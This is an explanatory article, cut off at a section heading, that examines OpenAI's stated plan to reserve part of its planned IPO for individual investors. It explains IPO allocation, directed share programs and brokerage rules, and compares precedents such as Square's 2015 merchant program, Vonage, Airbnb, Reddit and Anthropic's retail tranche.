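# Square, Tesla and SpaceX as precedents for selling OpenAI IPO shares to individual investors

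## What Friar said and how an IPO's shares are divided

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, intends to hold an initial public offering (IPO) in 2027, selling its shares to the public for the first time and listing them on a stock exchange. Investment banks run IPOs, and pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds usually buy most of the shares. Retail investors, who are people investing their own money, get a small part. Many of them can buy shares only once trading begins, from investors who already own them.

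In April 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, promised to reserve part of the company's IPO for individual investors. She cited as precedents Tesla, SpaceX and Square, the payments company where she used to be chief financial officer. Individuals got shares in these companies in different ways. Square offered IPO shares to its merchants, Tesla's individual shareholders mostly bought in the open market, and SpaceX sold a large block of its IPO through retail brokers.

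### The interview of 8 April 2026

Friar made the promise on CNBC. Reuters reported it the same day in *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors* (2026), and a brief dated 9 April, *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026), quotes her more fully. She said that OpenAI would "for sure" reserve some shares for individual investors when it went public, and that it had already tried selling to individuals in its latest funding round and had met "really strong demand".

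Friar gave two reasons for selling shares to individual investors. The first was trust. She said that "AI needs to garner trust in everything that we do," and that this was part of why retail "particularly speaks to me". The second was fairness. She wanted to make sure that "everyone partakes", rather than a very small group doing well while "everyone else gets left behind". She also said something closer to a sales pitch, that "everybody wants to own part of a rocket company" and that she hoped everyone would want to own part of ChatGPT too. She added that "it helps when you're a consumer brand".

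Friar had made the fairness argument a week earlier, in Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). She tied it to OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) should benefit humanity. She took this to mean access to the technology and "access to the economic upside that it's driving".

Friar's remarks about the precedents are harder to establish because the news reports mix her words with background. Her comments on Square appear only in paraphrase. *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* reports that she pointed to her time as finance chief of Square (now Block), when the company offered a "direct selling program" to small business owners and sellers. The usual term is a directed share program, a block of IPO shares that the banks set aside for people the company names. The reporter also writes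 that she "highlighted" Elon Musk's model with Tesla and SpaceX, but the brief has no quotation showing what she took Tesla's model to be. It is therefore unclear whether she meant Tesla's IPO or its later popularity with small investors, which are separate events.

Friar made the rocket remark about SpaceX, but the figure that circulated with it, "almost 30%" of the shares for retail buyers, came from the reporter in the brief. Reuters also gave "as much as 30 percent" as context. That was the planned allocation. When SpaceX listed in June, individuals received about 20% of the offering.

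Friar did not say what percentage of OpenAI's IPO shares would go to individual investors, so almost any allocation above zero would fulfill her promise to reserve "a portion" for them. She also declined to discuss dates, though she told CNBC it was "good hygiene" for a company of OpenAI's size to act like a public one.

### From the filing to the first trade

A company begins an American IPO by filing a registration statement on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The statement describes the company's business, accounts and risks, and how it plans to sell the shares. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors will later read.

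A company may first submit a draft registration statement confidentially. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explains that the regulator reviews the company's finances before prospective investors can see them. The company can revise the draft in response to the regulator's comments, but it must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before its managers start the roadshow to sell the deal to investors.

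During that tour, the underwriters, the investment banks that sell the IPO shares, collect orders. The prospectus usually gives a price range by then, such as $18 to $20 a share. Investors say how many shares they want and may set a maximum price. These orders are only indications of interest, and investors can withdraw them. The banks record the orders in a "book", which they use to estimate how many shares they could sell at each price.

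The company and the underwriters set the offer price, which every buyer in the IPO pays, usually on the evening before trading begins. SpaceX's IPO sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, for a total of around $75 billion, and was the largest stock market debut in history, according to RTTNews (2026).

The underwriters and the company then allocate the shares among investors. In a popular IPO, investors order far more shares than are on sale, and no rule requires the banks to fill orders proportionally. The banks have reasons to prefer institutions. A fund can take a million shares in one purchase, its order helps the banks judge the right price, and it will soon be a customer again. Reuters reported that retail investors have typically received only 5% to 10% of the shares in public offerings, but it cited no data, so the range is best read as a rule of thumb. It is a percentage of the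 shares on sale, which are usually a small part of the company.

The next morning the exchange matches buy and sell orders to set an opening price, which can be well above the offer price or below it. Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and they end their first day at $25. The people who received an allocation are up 25%, or $50 million in total. If the company had been able to sell at $25, that $50 million would have gone to the company. Selling shares for less than they then trade at is called underpricing, and it is the main reason investors want an allocation instead of waiting a day to buy. But when the shares open below the offer price, the people who waited do better.

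Two more terms apply to the weeks and months after trading begins. The first is the over-allotment option, or greenshoe. Underwriters normally sell somewhat more shares than the basic offering contains, and the greenshoe lets them buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. If the market price falls, they can buy those shares on the exchange instead, which supports the price. If the price holds up, they use the option. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, went public in the autumn of 2026 with a greenshoe of 147 million shares. The second term is the lock-up, under which employees, founders and earlier investors agree not to sell for a set period, commonly about six months. When a lock-up ends, many shares can become available for sale at once.

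An individual could become a shareholder by being on the company's list for a directed share program, by getting shares through a broker from a retail tranche (a part of the IPO set aside for the investing public, with no link to the company required), or by buying on the exchange once trading starts. The first two routes give the offer price, and the third gives the market price. Anyone with a brokerage account will be able to buy OpenAI stock on its first day of trading, whether or not Friar reserves any shares, so her promise can add only access at the offer price.

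### The trial run with bank clients

Friar's evidence of demand was the funding round that closed on 31 March. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which counts the new money as part of the company's value. More than $3 billion came from individuals investing through banks, the first time OpenAI had raised money this way. Friar told CNBC, in the interview that Reuters reported, that the original target for individuals was $1 billion and that banks such as JP Morgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs placed the shares. She called that sale the largest private placement those banks had ever done.

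A private placement is a sale of shares without public registration. American law allows it on the theory that the buyers can look after themselves, so it restricts who can buy. Companies mostly sell to "accredited investors". Under the long-standing test, individuals qualify if they had an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 with a spouse or partner), or if their net worth is more than $1 million, excluding their main home. People with certain professional licences also qualify. Banks often set stricter requirements for sought-after deals.

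A buyer in a private sale gets no SEC-reviewed prospectus, and the company decides what to disclose, subject to the general law against fraud. The shares don't trade on an exchange and the law restricts their resale, so the buyer may be unable to sell for years. In a registered IPO, anyone may buy, regardless of wealth, if an underwriter or broker will allocate them shares, and they can normally sell the next day unless they have agreed to a lock-up.

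The $3 billion therefore shows only that wealthy clients of large banks wanted more OpenAI stock than the company had planned to sell them, at a valuation of $852 billion. It doesn't show whether a shop owner or a ChatGPT subscriber with $500 to invest would have bought shares, because they could not have taken part. The sum was three times the target, but $1 billion was a modest target for a round this size. Even $3 billion was about 2.5% of the total. Axios reported that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had together committed $110 billion.

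A plan announced the same day did give ordinary savers a way to invest in OpenAI. Several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest, the firm led by Cathie Wood, would hold its shares. Anyone can buy into these funds because they trade on an exchange, but the stake in OpenAI is indirect and mixed with the fund's other investments.

### The filing and the slipping date

When Friar spoke, an IPO within the year looked likely. OpenAI then sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1 and announced this on 8 June. *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) is a few lines long and does not mention individual investors. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It said it had not decided on timing and that it might be a while, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". The notice cites Rule 135, which lets a company publish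 limited details of a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell.

The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) repeated an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI could go public as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* interpreted the two companies' filings as a sign that they wanted to be ready to go public at any time. Three weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was weighing a delay to 2027 while its chief executive, Sam Altman, held out for the $1 trillion valuation.

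Friar told an all-hands meeting on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) adds that an earlier listing depended on growth holding up. Friar also played down the IPO, calling it a milestone and "another fundraise", according to Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’*, which draws on a CNBC story with two anonymous sources. She said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, and that it was fine if Anthropic listed first, which it did.

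Since then the expected date has become slightly clearer, while the finances have become less comfortable. Altman said in a September interview that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 4 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the narrowest date but names no source for it.

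The same EconoTimes article reports that OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion privately in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor interest fell short and it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, adds that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, and that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. These figures don't measure what individuals would pay. But Friar's "really strong demand" dates from March, when the price was about a third lower than OpenAI is asking now, so it would be a mistake to assume that demand is still as strong.

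An IPO could also help OpenAI collect the $35 billion that Amazon has committed to the March round but not yet paid. Axios reported that the money depends on OpenAI meeting certain conditions, such as going public before the end of 2028.

OpenAI has said nothing more about reserving IPO shares for individual investors since Friar's television interview in April. It has not announced what percentage they would get, which brokers would sell the shares, who would qualify or whether individual buyers would face a lock-up. These details belong in the prospectus, which OpenAI has not yet published.

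### The argument in pieces

Her remarks were an interview and not a treatise, and it would be unfair to hold every phrase to account. They do contain an argument, however, and it can be written out:

1. Consumer brands attract individual buyers, and OpenAI is a consumer brand.
2. Having many individual owners helps the company, and it builds public trust in AI.
3. Square, Tesla and SpaceX show how to bring this about.

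The second half of the first premise has become less simple since April. At the March round, businesses accounted for a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and Friar told Axios that she expected half by the end of the year. By November, most of the revenue came from businesses, as Kitson reported from Brockman's talk. In a memo of 3 December, which Constantin describes from Bloomberg's reporting, Brockman told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. But ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a person who likes a product may want the share without asking which customers provide the revenue. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether people buy shares this way and whether they should.

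The second premise combines two claims, that individual shareholders are useful to OpenAI and that owning shares makes people trust AI more. The first could be true without the second, since individual shareholders might be useful as patient holders or loyal customers. And if owning shares does affect trust, it can presumably reduce it too. Someone who buys at the offer price and watches the shares fall by a third may end up trusting AI less.

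The size of the offering also limits how far "everyone partakes" can be true. If OpenAI listed at $1.25 trillion and raised $75 billion, the amount SpaceX set out to raise, it would be selling 6% of itself. A retail share of 10%, the top of the usual range, would come to $7.5 billion, or 0.6% of the company, which is about $6 for each weekly ChatGPT user. A 30% share would come to $22.5 billion, or 1.8% of the company. Both sums are large for a retail offering and several times what the bank clients put in, but existing owners would keep nearly all of the economic upside.

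Each precedent can support the plan only if it sold shares to individuals at the offer price, as Friar's promise implies, and only if someone benefited. It is doubtful that Tesla met the first condition, since most of its small shareholders paid the market price. Friar knew Square's offering from the inside, and the mechanism it used is the oldest and best documented of the three.

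## How a directed share program works

A directed share program is a block of IPO shares that the underwriters set aside, at the company's request, for people the company names, who may buy them at the offer price. The wording hardly varies between prospectuses. On the cover of Square's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015), the underwriters reserve "up to" a percentage of the shares for the company's existing sellers. That percentage is a maximum, so the people named may buy much less. It is blank in this first filing, which is normal.

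Directed share programs commonly reserve around 5% of the offering. The shares usually go to employees' relatives, suppliers and business partners, which is why an older name for them is "friends and family shares". A company has to ask for the block because the banks want the stock for their big clients. Roberts (2026), in *From SpaceX to Jersey Mike’s, companies are finally taking retail investors seriously*, quotes Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs: "From the banks' point of view, they want 100%." Ritter says many of these clients stay with the banks partly for the chance to buy underpriced shares.

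### Arrangements that look similar

In a retail tranche, brokers offer the shares to their own customers and decide who gets them, so the company doesn't draw up a list. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's used this method in July 2026. Roberts reports that it made sure IPO shares were available on Robinhood, Kraken and SoFi, where buyers did not have to be Jersey Mike's customers. A company can use both methods at once, as SpaceX did with a 5% directed share program and a much larger retail tranche.

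A company issues employee stock awards as pay under a compensation plan, often years before the IPO, and the awards don't come out of the shares being sold in the offering. Employees may also buy shares through a directed share program, but they pay the offer price like everyone else.

Participants in a directed share program pay full price for their shares, though people sometimes wrongly describe these programs as giving shares to customers. Airbnb did make a gift before its 2020 IPO, when it put about 9 million shares into an endowment fund for the benefit of its hosts, but this was separate from the program that let hosts buy shares. Uber and Lyft came close to a gift in 2019, when they paid long-serving drivers cash bonuses that the drivers could spend on IPO shares.

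A direct listing, which Spotify used in 2018, cannot include a directed share program. Existing shareholders start selling on the exchange, and no bank sells a block of shares at a fixed price, so there are no shares to reserve.

### From the list to the allotment

The company begins by deciding who is eligible. It can list employees' relatives by name, but it needs a rule for customers, such as having an account in good standing opened before a certain date. That date should fall before news of the program gets out, or people will sign up just to get shares. The rule usually excludes customers abroad, because selling to the public in another country means complying with that country's securities law. Square's prospectus says that neither the company nor its banks had done anything to permit the offering outside the United States.

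An administrator, usually a brokerage arm of one of the underwriters or a specialist online platform, then runs the program. It invites the people on the list, gives them the preliminary prospectus, opens accounts for those who need one, and asks each how many shares they would like. The request binds neither side, and at this stage the participant has seen at most a price range.

Once the registration statement takes effect and the company sets the offer price, the requests can become purchases. Some administrators ask every participant to confirm at the final price. Others treat the request as a conditional order, which they accept unless the participant has withdrawn it. The difference matters more when the price falls, because a participant who was never asked to confirm may not realize that a request made weeks earlier has become a purchase.

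If participants want more shares than the block contains, the administrator cuts the requests back. Any shares they don't take return to the main offering, where the underwriters sell them at the same price to what the prospectus calls the "general public," though most of those buyers are institutions.

Customers have little time to decide whether to buy shares in a directed program. Anthropic's IPO had no such program but followed the usual calendar. The company announced its price range and started its roadshow on 10 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the registration took effect and the company priced the shares on 18 November, with trading to begin the next morning. On that schedule, a customer who had never bought a share would have had eight days to read the prospectus, open an account and decide.

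### What the company may say, and when

American law restricts how a company can sell an IPO, with different rules at each stage. These rules constrain a customer program more than an ordinary offering because the company is writing to thousands of people who aren't professional investors.

Before a company publicly files its registration statement, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids it to offer the shares to the public. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping", and an "offer" can include publicity that stirs up interest in the stock. Rule 135, which OpenAI cited in June, permits only a bare notice that does not name the underwriters. Anthropic (2026) published such a notice on 1 June. A company may sound out large institutions privately before or after it files, but there is no such exception for individuals such as shopkeepers or ChatGPT subscribers.

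OpenAI has submitted only a confidential draft, so it is still at this stage and cannot yet invite its users to request shares. The same rules may be enough to explain why it has said nothing about individual investors since April.

After the public filing, the company may make offers but may not complete a sale. Anthropic (2026) included the standard warning in its 26 October announcement that the securities "may not be sold, nor may offers to buy be accepted" until the registration takes effect. Requests in a directed program are therefore not binding. Written offers in this period must be in the form of a prospectus or meet the conditions of one of a few exceptions. One exception, Rule 134, lets a company email customers to ask whether they are interested, if the email includes or links to the preliminary prospectus. The email must also explain that the company can take no money yet and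 that the customer may withdraw at any time before acceptance.

In an IPO, a broker must send the preliminary prospectus to expected buyers at least 48 hours before confirming their purchases. The final prospectus, which includes the price, counts as delivered once the company files it with the SEC, so most buyers don't get a copy unless they look for one. Dealers who trade the stock may have to supply a prospectus for some time afterwards (25 days, according to Square's filing).

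The rules guarantee that customers can read about the risks before buying, but they may not get through a few hundred pages in a week.

### Who may buy, and who may sell

A second set of rules comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the SEC supervises. IPO shares are often worth more the next day, so brokers are tempted to keep them or use them as favors.

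FINRA's *5130. Restrictions on the Purchase and Sale of Initial Equity Public Offerings* bars brokerages from selling IPO shares to "restricted persons", a group that includes other brokerages, their staff, many of the staff's close relatives, and people who manage money for funds. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2019) says the aim is to stop industry insiders from using their position to buy new issues "at the expense of public customers". Every buyer's account therefore needs a statement, no more than a year old, that it is eligible. To provide this, participants in a directed share program answer questions such as whether their brother-in-law works for a bank.

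The rules are looser for shares that the company directs. A restricted person, such as a fund manager, may buy them if the company names that person in writing. Brokerages remain excluded. Their staff, and the lawyers and accountants who advise the lead underwriter, are also excluded unless they or an immediate relative work for the company or sit on its board. A stockbroker who is a customer of the company therefore can't take part unless, for example, they are married to one of its engineers.

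There is a separate exemption for mass programs, and it is the one a consumer company would look at. It lets even the stockbroker in, on four conditions:

- The company offers the chance to buy to at least 10,000 people.
- Everyone may buy the same number of shares, or receives a number set by a formula that the company fixed beforehand and applies uniformly.
- If there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery or some other method without discretion picks the buyers.
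- Restricted persons are not unusually numerous in the group, compared with the investing public.

In a customer program, a company may favor its best customers or pick participants by hand, as long as it screens out brokerage staff. It has to treat customers equally only if it wants to skip that screening.

FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions*, which took effect in 2011, bans "spinning", in which a bank gives IPO shares to the executives of companies whose business it has or wants. The ban does not cover shares that the company going public directs in writing, provided the bank has no influence on the choice. Since 2020, the exemptions for directed shares in this rule and Rule 5130 have also covered blocks that a selling shareholder or an affiliate of the company directs. A company can therefore direct underpriced shares to the chief executive of an important supplier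 when the bank could not have offered them. This is presumably allowed because the company is giving away its own money. That reasoning is stronger when a founder who owns half of the company chooses the recipients than when a hired manager who owns very little of it does.

Rule 5131 also contains FINRA's only lock-up requirement for directed shares. If officers and directors are under a lock-up, it must cover any shares they buy through the program. For everyone else, a lock-up is a matter of contract. Employees have often already signed one for the stock they hold, and friends and relatives sometimes have to sign one. Customers usually don't, and one reason to exempt them is that a hedge fund that bought at the same price can sell on the first morning. The drawback for the company is that these customers can also sell on the first day.

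### Sharing out too few shares

Suppose 20,000 people request a total of 4 million shares from a program that has 1 million. The administrator could fill 25% of each request, which is called pro rata allotment, or give each person 50 shares.

Someone who asked for 200 shares gets 50 under either equal or pro rata allotment. Pro rata allotment gives more shares than equal allotment to everyone who asked for more than 200, and fewer to everyone who asked for less. The table shows one set of requests totaling 4 million shares.

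| Participants | Shares requested by each | Pro rata: shares each | Equal: shares each | Group's part of the block, pro rata | Group's part of the block, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 15 | 50 | 15% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 900 | 225 | 50 | 45% | 10% |

At an offer price of $20, an investor needs $18,000 to spare to request 900 shares. Under pro rata allotment, the 2,000 people who can do that get 45% of the block. If the shares rise by $5 on the first day, each of them gains $1,125, while each of the 10,000 small buyers gains $75. Under equal allotment, every buyer gains $250. Equal allotment is the obvious choice for a company that wants to say "everyone partakes", as Friar did.

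Each method encourages a different kind of gaming. Pro rata allocation rewards exaggeration because requests are free. A person who wants 50 shares and expects to receive 25% of their request will ask for 200. If nearly everyone then doubles their request, the percentage filled falls to about 12.5%, so those who doubled receive about what they would have anyway, and those who asked only for what they wanted receive less. If demand turns out to be weak, the administrator may fill an inflated request in full, leaving the buyer owing $4,000 for more shares than they wanted. Equal allotment instead rewards extra names, so participants add spouses and second accounts to the list.

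Companies can mix the methods, for example by filling every request up to 30 shares and dividing the rest pro rata. They can also hold a lottery, in which 5,000 winners might get 200 shares each and the other 15,000 applicants none. A lottery is the only workable option for a group as large as ChatGPT's weekly users.

### Friends, family and the dot-com bubble

Scarce shares at a low price are valuable to whoever hands them out, and this affects how hard the company's managers bargain with the banks. The best-known evidence is in *IPO Pricing in the Dot-com Bubble* by Alexander Ljungqvist and William Wilhelm (2003), which covers roughly 2,200 American IPOs from 1996 to 2000. The average first-day gain rose from about 17% in 1996 to 73% in 1999, and was still 58% in 2000. Companies were leaving large sums to the first buyers, and it was unclear why their managers accepted this.

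Ljungqvist and Wilhelm argued that managers had less reason than before to object to a low price. Chief executives and other insiders owned smaller stakes and sold fewer of their own shares in the IPO, so a low price cost them less. Friends-and-family programs had also become much more common, and companies that had one saw larger first-day gains than otherwise similar companies. After accounting for these changes, Ljungqvist and Wilhelm found little special about pricing in 1999 and 2000.

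A hypothetical example shows how the incentive could work. A company sells 10 million shares at $20, with 5% set aside for the program, and the stock rises 73%, or $14.60, on the first day. The company has given up $146 million, and the friends and family who bought the 500,000 reserved shares have gained $7.3 million. A chief executive who owns 1% of the company bears at most about $1.5 million of the company's cost, and the gratitude of everyone on the list may well be worth that to the executive.

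The study does not prove that programs cause underpricing. A company that expects its stock to jump has more reason to set up a program, and its friends have more reason to ask for one. The dot-com years were also an extreme period, and friends picked by name differ from customers who qualify by rule, because a manager gets little private benefit from enriching 10,000 strangers. But managers may feel just as much pressure to underprice when selling to customers, since no manager wants to sell them a stock that falls the next day. The surest way to avoid that is to price the IPO low, but the company then raises less money on every share it sells, including the 90% or more that go to other people.

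### Four companies that sold to their customers

The best-known example is Boston Beer, the brewer of Samuel Adams, which in 1995 put coupons in six-packs that let drinkers apply for shares in its IPO. Drinkers could buy a fixed lot of 33 shares at $15 each, or $495 in all, while institutions paid $20. Roberts describes the offer as a chance to buy at the issuing price, but the drinkers' price was lower. The company had 30,000 lots to sell, received far more checks than that, and had to return most of the money. Those who got shares were a third ahead before trading began, but a few years later the price was under $10, well below what they had paid.

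Boston Beer sold the 990,000 shares itself, alongside the underwritten offering and at a different price, to anyone who had bought the beer, so the sale wasn't a directed share program as defined above. It was closer to a small, separate public offering. It is an excellent precedent for treating customers well, but a company that sells shares to customers through underwriters at the common offer price is promising them a less generous deal.

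Vonage, an internet telephone company, ran a true directed share program in May 2006. The underwriters reserved 13.5% of the offering, about 4.2 million shares, for customers at $17. The stock closed its first day at $14.85 and lost more than half its value by the end of the summer. Some customers refused to pay for their shares, which had already fallen below the offering price. Vonage had agreed to cover the underwriters if participants defaulted, and it took back about a million shares, roughly a quarter of those reserved.

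A few of those customers had good reason to complain. The program's website had told them that they had received no shares, and they learned otherwise only after the price had dropped. In 2009 FINRA penalized Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and UBS for failing to supervise the program properly, and the three banks paid about $845,000 in fines and compensation, a small amount for banks of their size. Rule 5131, which came later, covers shares that a buyer returns when the stock is trading above the offer price. The banks must use these shares to cover their own short position, offer them at random to customers with unfilled orders, or sell them and give the profit to charity. The rule has no similar requirement for shares returned at a loss, so the banks and the company still settle between themselves what to do with those, as they did for Vonage.

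Airbnb's program in December 2020 had the opposite result. It reserved up to 3.5 million shares, about 7% of the offering, for hosts in the United States, who could sell as soon as trading began. The offer price was $68 and the stock closed its first day at $144.71, so a host who bought 100 shares was up $7,671. If hosts bought all the reserved shares, they gained about $268 million that day, which Airbnb could in principle have raised itself by selling the shares at the closing price. This can be seen as a generous thank-you to people who had just lost most of a year's bookings to the pandemic, or as a pricing mistake that hosts also benefited from. Investors outside the program, who bought the other 93% of the offering, made the same gain per share.

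Reddit took the most care in deciding who deserved shares. For its IPO in March 2024, it reserved 8% of the offering, or 1.76 million shares, for users and moderators, along with some directors and friends and relatives of staff. Users had to live in the United States and have opened their accounts before 1 January 2024. Reddit gave priority to a group it picked itself, then ranked users by "karma", the points they earn from other users' votes, and moderators by how much moderating they had done. Participants from outside the company had no lock-up, and Reddit warned in its prospectus that quick selling by them could make the price more volatile. The shares rose 48% on the first day, from $34 to $50.44.

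Four cases are too few for statistics, and the hot markets of 1995 and 2020 explain much of the results. Still, the design of the programs explains little of how the customers fared. Of the three true programs, Vonage's reserved the largest percentage of shares, but its customers did worst because they received the right to buy at $17 a stock that the market soon valued at $12. Customers who buy through a directed share program gain if the IPO is underpriced and lose if it is overpriced.

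### Anthropic's choice

Anthropic, the company most like OpenAI to have gone public, did not use a directed share program. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has no sentence about sellers like the one on Square's cover. According to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026), the filing provided only that the banks might set aside shares for their online brokerage customers. People who had talked to Bloomberg gave the figure of 15% to 20% of the IPO for individuals. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) attributes the same range to the S-1, which seems to be a mistake.

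The terms became firmer in stages. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* reports that an amendment of 2 November named six retail brokerage platforms. According to Randall, JPMorgan led the sale to individuals in the United States and Citigroup coordinated it abroad. Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* adds that a British platform, RetailBook, handled investors in the United Kingdom. The offering was also open to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and parts of the European Economic Area, a much wider area than the customer programs had reached with their American lists.

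According to Bercea's account of the final prospectus, individuals in all countries combined received less than 20% of the shares, through brokers that included Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*TRADE. The prospectus describes no directed share program. Paying users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got no advantage, and Anthropic warned on its IPO website that no investor was sure of getting any shares. Lock-ups applied to directors, officers and nearly all existing shareholders for up to 180 days, and to the founders and some large holders for up to a year, though employees and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. People who bought in the offering were not subject to the lock-ups.

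Anthropic sold about 956 million shares and its seven co-founders sold about 24 million more, all at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78. The total rose to 1.127 billion shares once the underwriters had used their whole over-allotment option, according to the closing notice from Anthropic (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, so individuals with an allocation were up 34%. If they had close to 20% of the basic offering of 980 million shares, their gain at that moment was around $5.6 billion. That is about twenty times the most that Airbnb's hosts could have made on their first day, and Anthropic did not have to decide which of its users deserved shares.

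## Square's sale of IPO shares to its merchants in 2015

Square makes card readers and software that small businesses use to take payments, and it calls these businesses its sellers. By 2015 it had more than two million sellers, including coffee shops, cab drivers and market stalls. It lost $154 million in 2014 on revenue of $850 million. When Square listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 November 2015, its sellers could buy up to 5% of the IPO at the offer price.

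The shares offered to Square's merchants belonged to a charitable fund and reached them through the underwriters and an online broker called LOYAL3. Square called this a directed share program. The 2026 press reports call it a "direct selling program", which is misleading because Square did not sell these shares and the sale went through intermediaries.

### The email to sellers

When Square filed its registration statement on 14 October 2015, it offered the program only to existing sellers. In an amended filing (*S-1/A*) on 6 November, it added users of Square Cash, its app for sending money to friends, and set the maximum at 5% of the shares in the basic offering. That number of shares would not grow if the underwriters used their over-allotment option. Square excluded its directors and executive officers.

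On 9 November Square emailed its sellers and Square Cash customers under the subject line "Own a part of Square". The law treats such an email as a written offer of shares, so the text is public as Square's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2015). Square relied on Rule 433, which allows more persuasion than the bare inquiry that Rule 134 permits, as long as the company files what it sends and directs readers to the prospectus. Square therefore told recipients who wanted to forward the email to another of their own addresses to leave it unchanged, so that the link to the prospectus would still work.

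Buyers had to live in the United States and spend at least $100, and they paid no transaction fee. The email gave no maximum. Each recipient got a code for one transaction, and enrollment was first come, first served. Unlike pro rata allotment, this method gives people no reason to ask for more shares than they want, but it favors those who open the email first, so merchants busy running a shop may miss out. Merchants had nine days before Square set the price.

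Merchants enrolled for an amount of money and could receive fractions of a share, so a change in the IPO price changed the number of shares they received without changing what they owed. The advertised range was $11 to $13 at the time of the email. At $12, $500 would have bought about 42 shares. At the eventual price of $9, it would have bought about 56.

### LOYAL3

LOYAL3 was a San Francisco brokerage that specialized in selling IPO shares to people with little money to invest. A few months before Square's offering, Fortune (2015) reported that LOYAL3 typically got 5% of an IPO from the banks running it and sold those shares to individuals, who could invest as little as $100. It charged them no commission. Marketplace's *Twitter IPO* (2013) reported that the company going public paid the fees instead. In that piece, LOYAL3's chief executive, Barry Schneider, described pooling small investors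 who were excited about a brand into one big investor. In Square's IPO, LOYAL3 was also a co-manager, a junior member of the group of underwriters.

Merchants who bought through LOYAL3 had no lock-up and could sell as soon as trading began, but they couldn't choose the time of the sale. Square warned in its prospectus that LOYAL3 would combine customers' sell orders and carry them out "typically only once per day". According to Finovate, this batching was one of the ways LOYAL3 could offer free trades. On Square's first day, the shares opened at $11.20 and reached $14.78, a difference of about $344 on 96 shares. Merchants got the price when LOYAL3 sent in the batch, so they couldn't try to sell near the high as a hedge fund could.

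LOYAL3 told companies that individuals were more loyal shareholders than big institutions. One of its executives, Stephen Klein, told Tearsheet that companies used the platform because they saw the value of offering IPO shares to people who cared about them, such as customers and employees. These were sales claims from a firm that depended on companies for its income. That dependence was also its weakness, because it earned little when few companies hired it. *The Death Of Loyal3*, a blog post by Access IPOs, called the business model flawed and suggested that there may not have been enough IPOs in 2016.

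LOYAL3 closed in May 2017, eighteen months after Square's IPO. ThinkAdvisor (2017) reported that another broker, Folio Investing, took over more than 200,000 accounts and moved them to a new website, FolioFirst. Folio Investing charged these customers a monthly fee, which it called very low. Even a very low fee is a nuisance to someone with a few hundred dollars in one stock, so any merchant who still held Square shares at LOYAL3 had a reason to sell or move them.

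### A charity as the seller

In most IPOs, the company creates new shares and receives the money for them. Square did this with 25.65 million of the 27 million shares in its basic offering (Square, 2015). The other 1.35 million (5%), which were set aside for the merchants, came from the Start Small Foundation, a charitable fund created by Jack Dorsey, Square's co-founder and chief executive.

Start Small was a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donors to such a fund give up ownership of their money or shares, usually in return for a tax deduction, and then recommend how the charity should use them. Fortune (2015) reported that Dorsey had given 15 million shares, a fifth of his stake, to Start Small and back to Square. The fund was meant to invest in artists, musicians and local businesses, with a focus on poorer communities.

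At $9 a share, the block was worth $12.15 million before the underwriters' fees, and none of the proceeds went to Square. The company told its merchants this in the email, which may have made the offer more attractive. Dorsey had made the donation earlier, when he gave the shares away. Merchants who bought them were not donating, since they paid the same price as a pension fund and got the same stock.

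In an ordinary underpriced IPO, the company bears the cost of the discount, but here the charity, Start Small, paid for the merchants' discount. Square closed its first day at $13.07, so Start Small had sold its 1.35 million shares for about $5.5 million less than they were worth at the close. If merchants bought the whole block, they received that gain at the expense of a fund meant to help small businesses, among others. The program cost Square almost nothing, because selling existing shares diluted nobody and the company could still raise money for itself from the other 95% of the basic offering.

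### The price of $9

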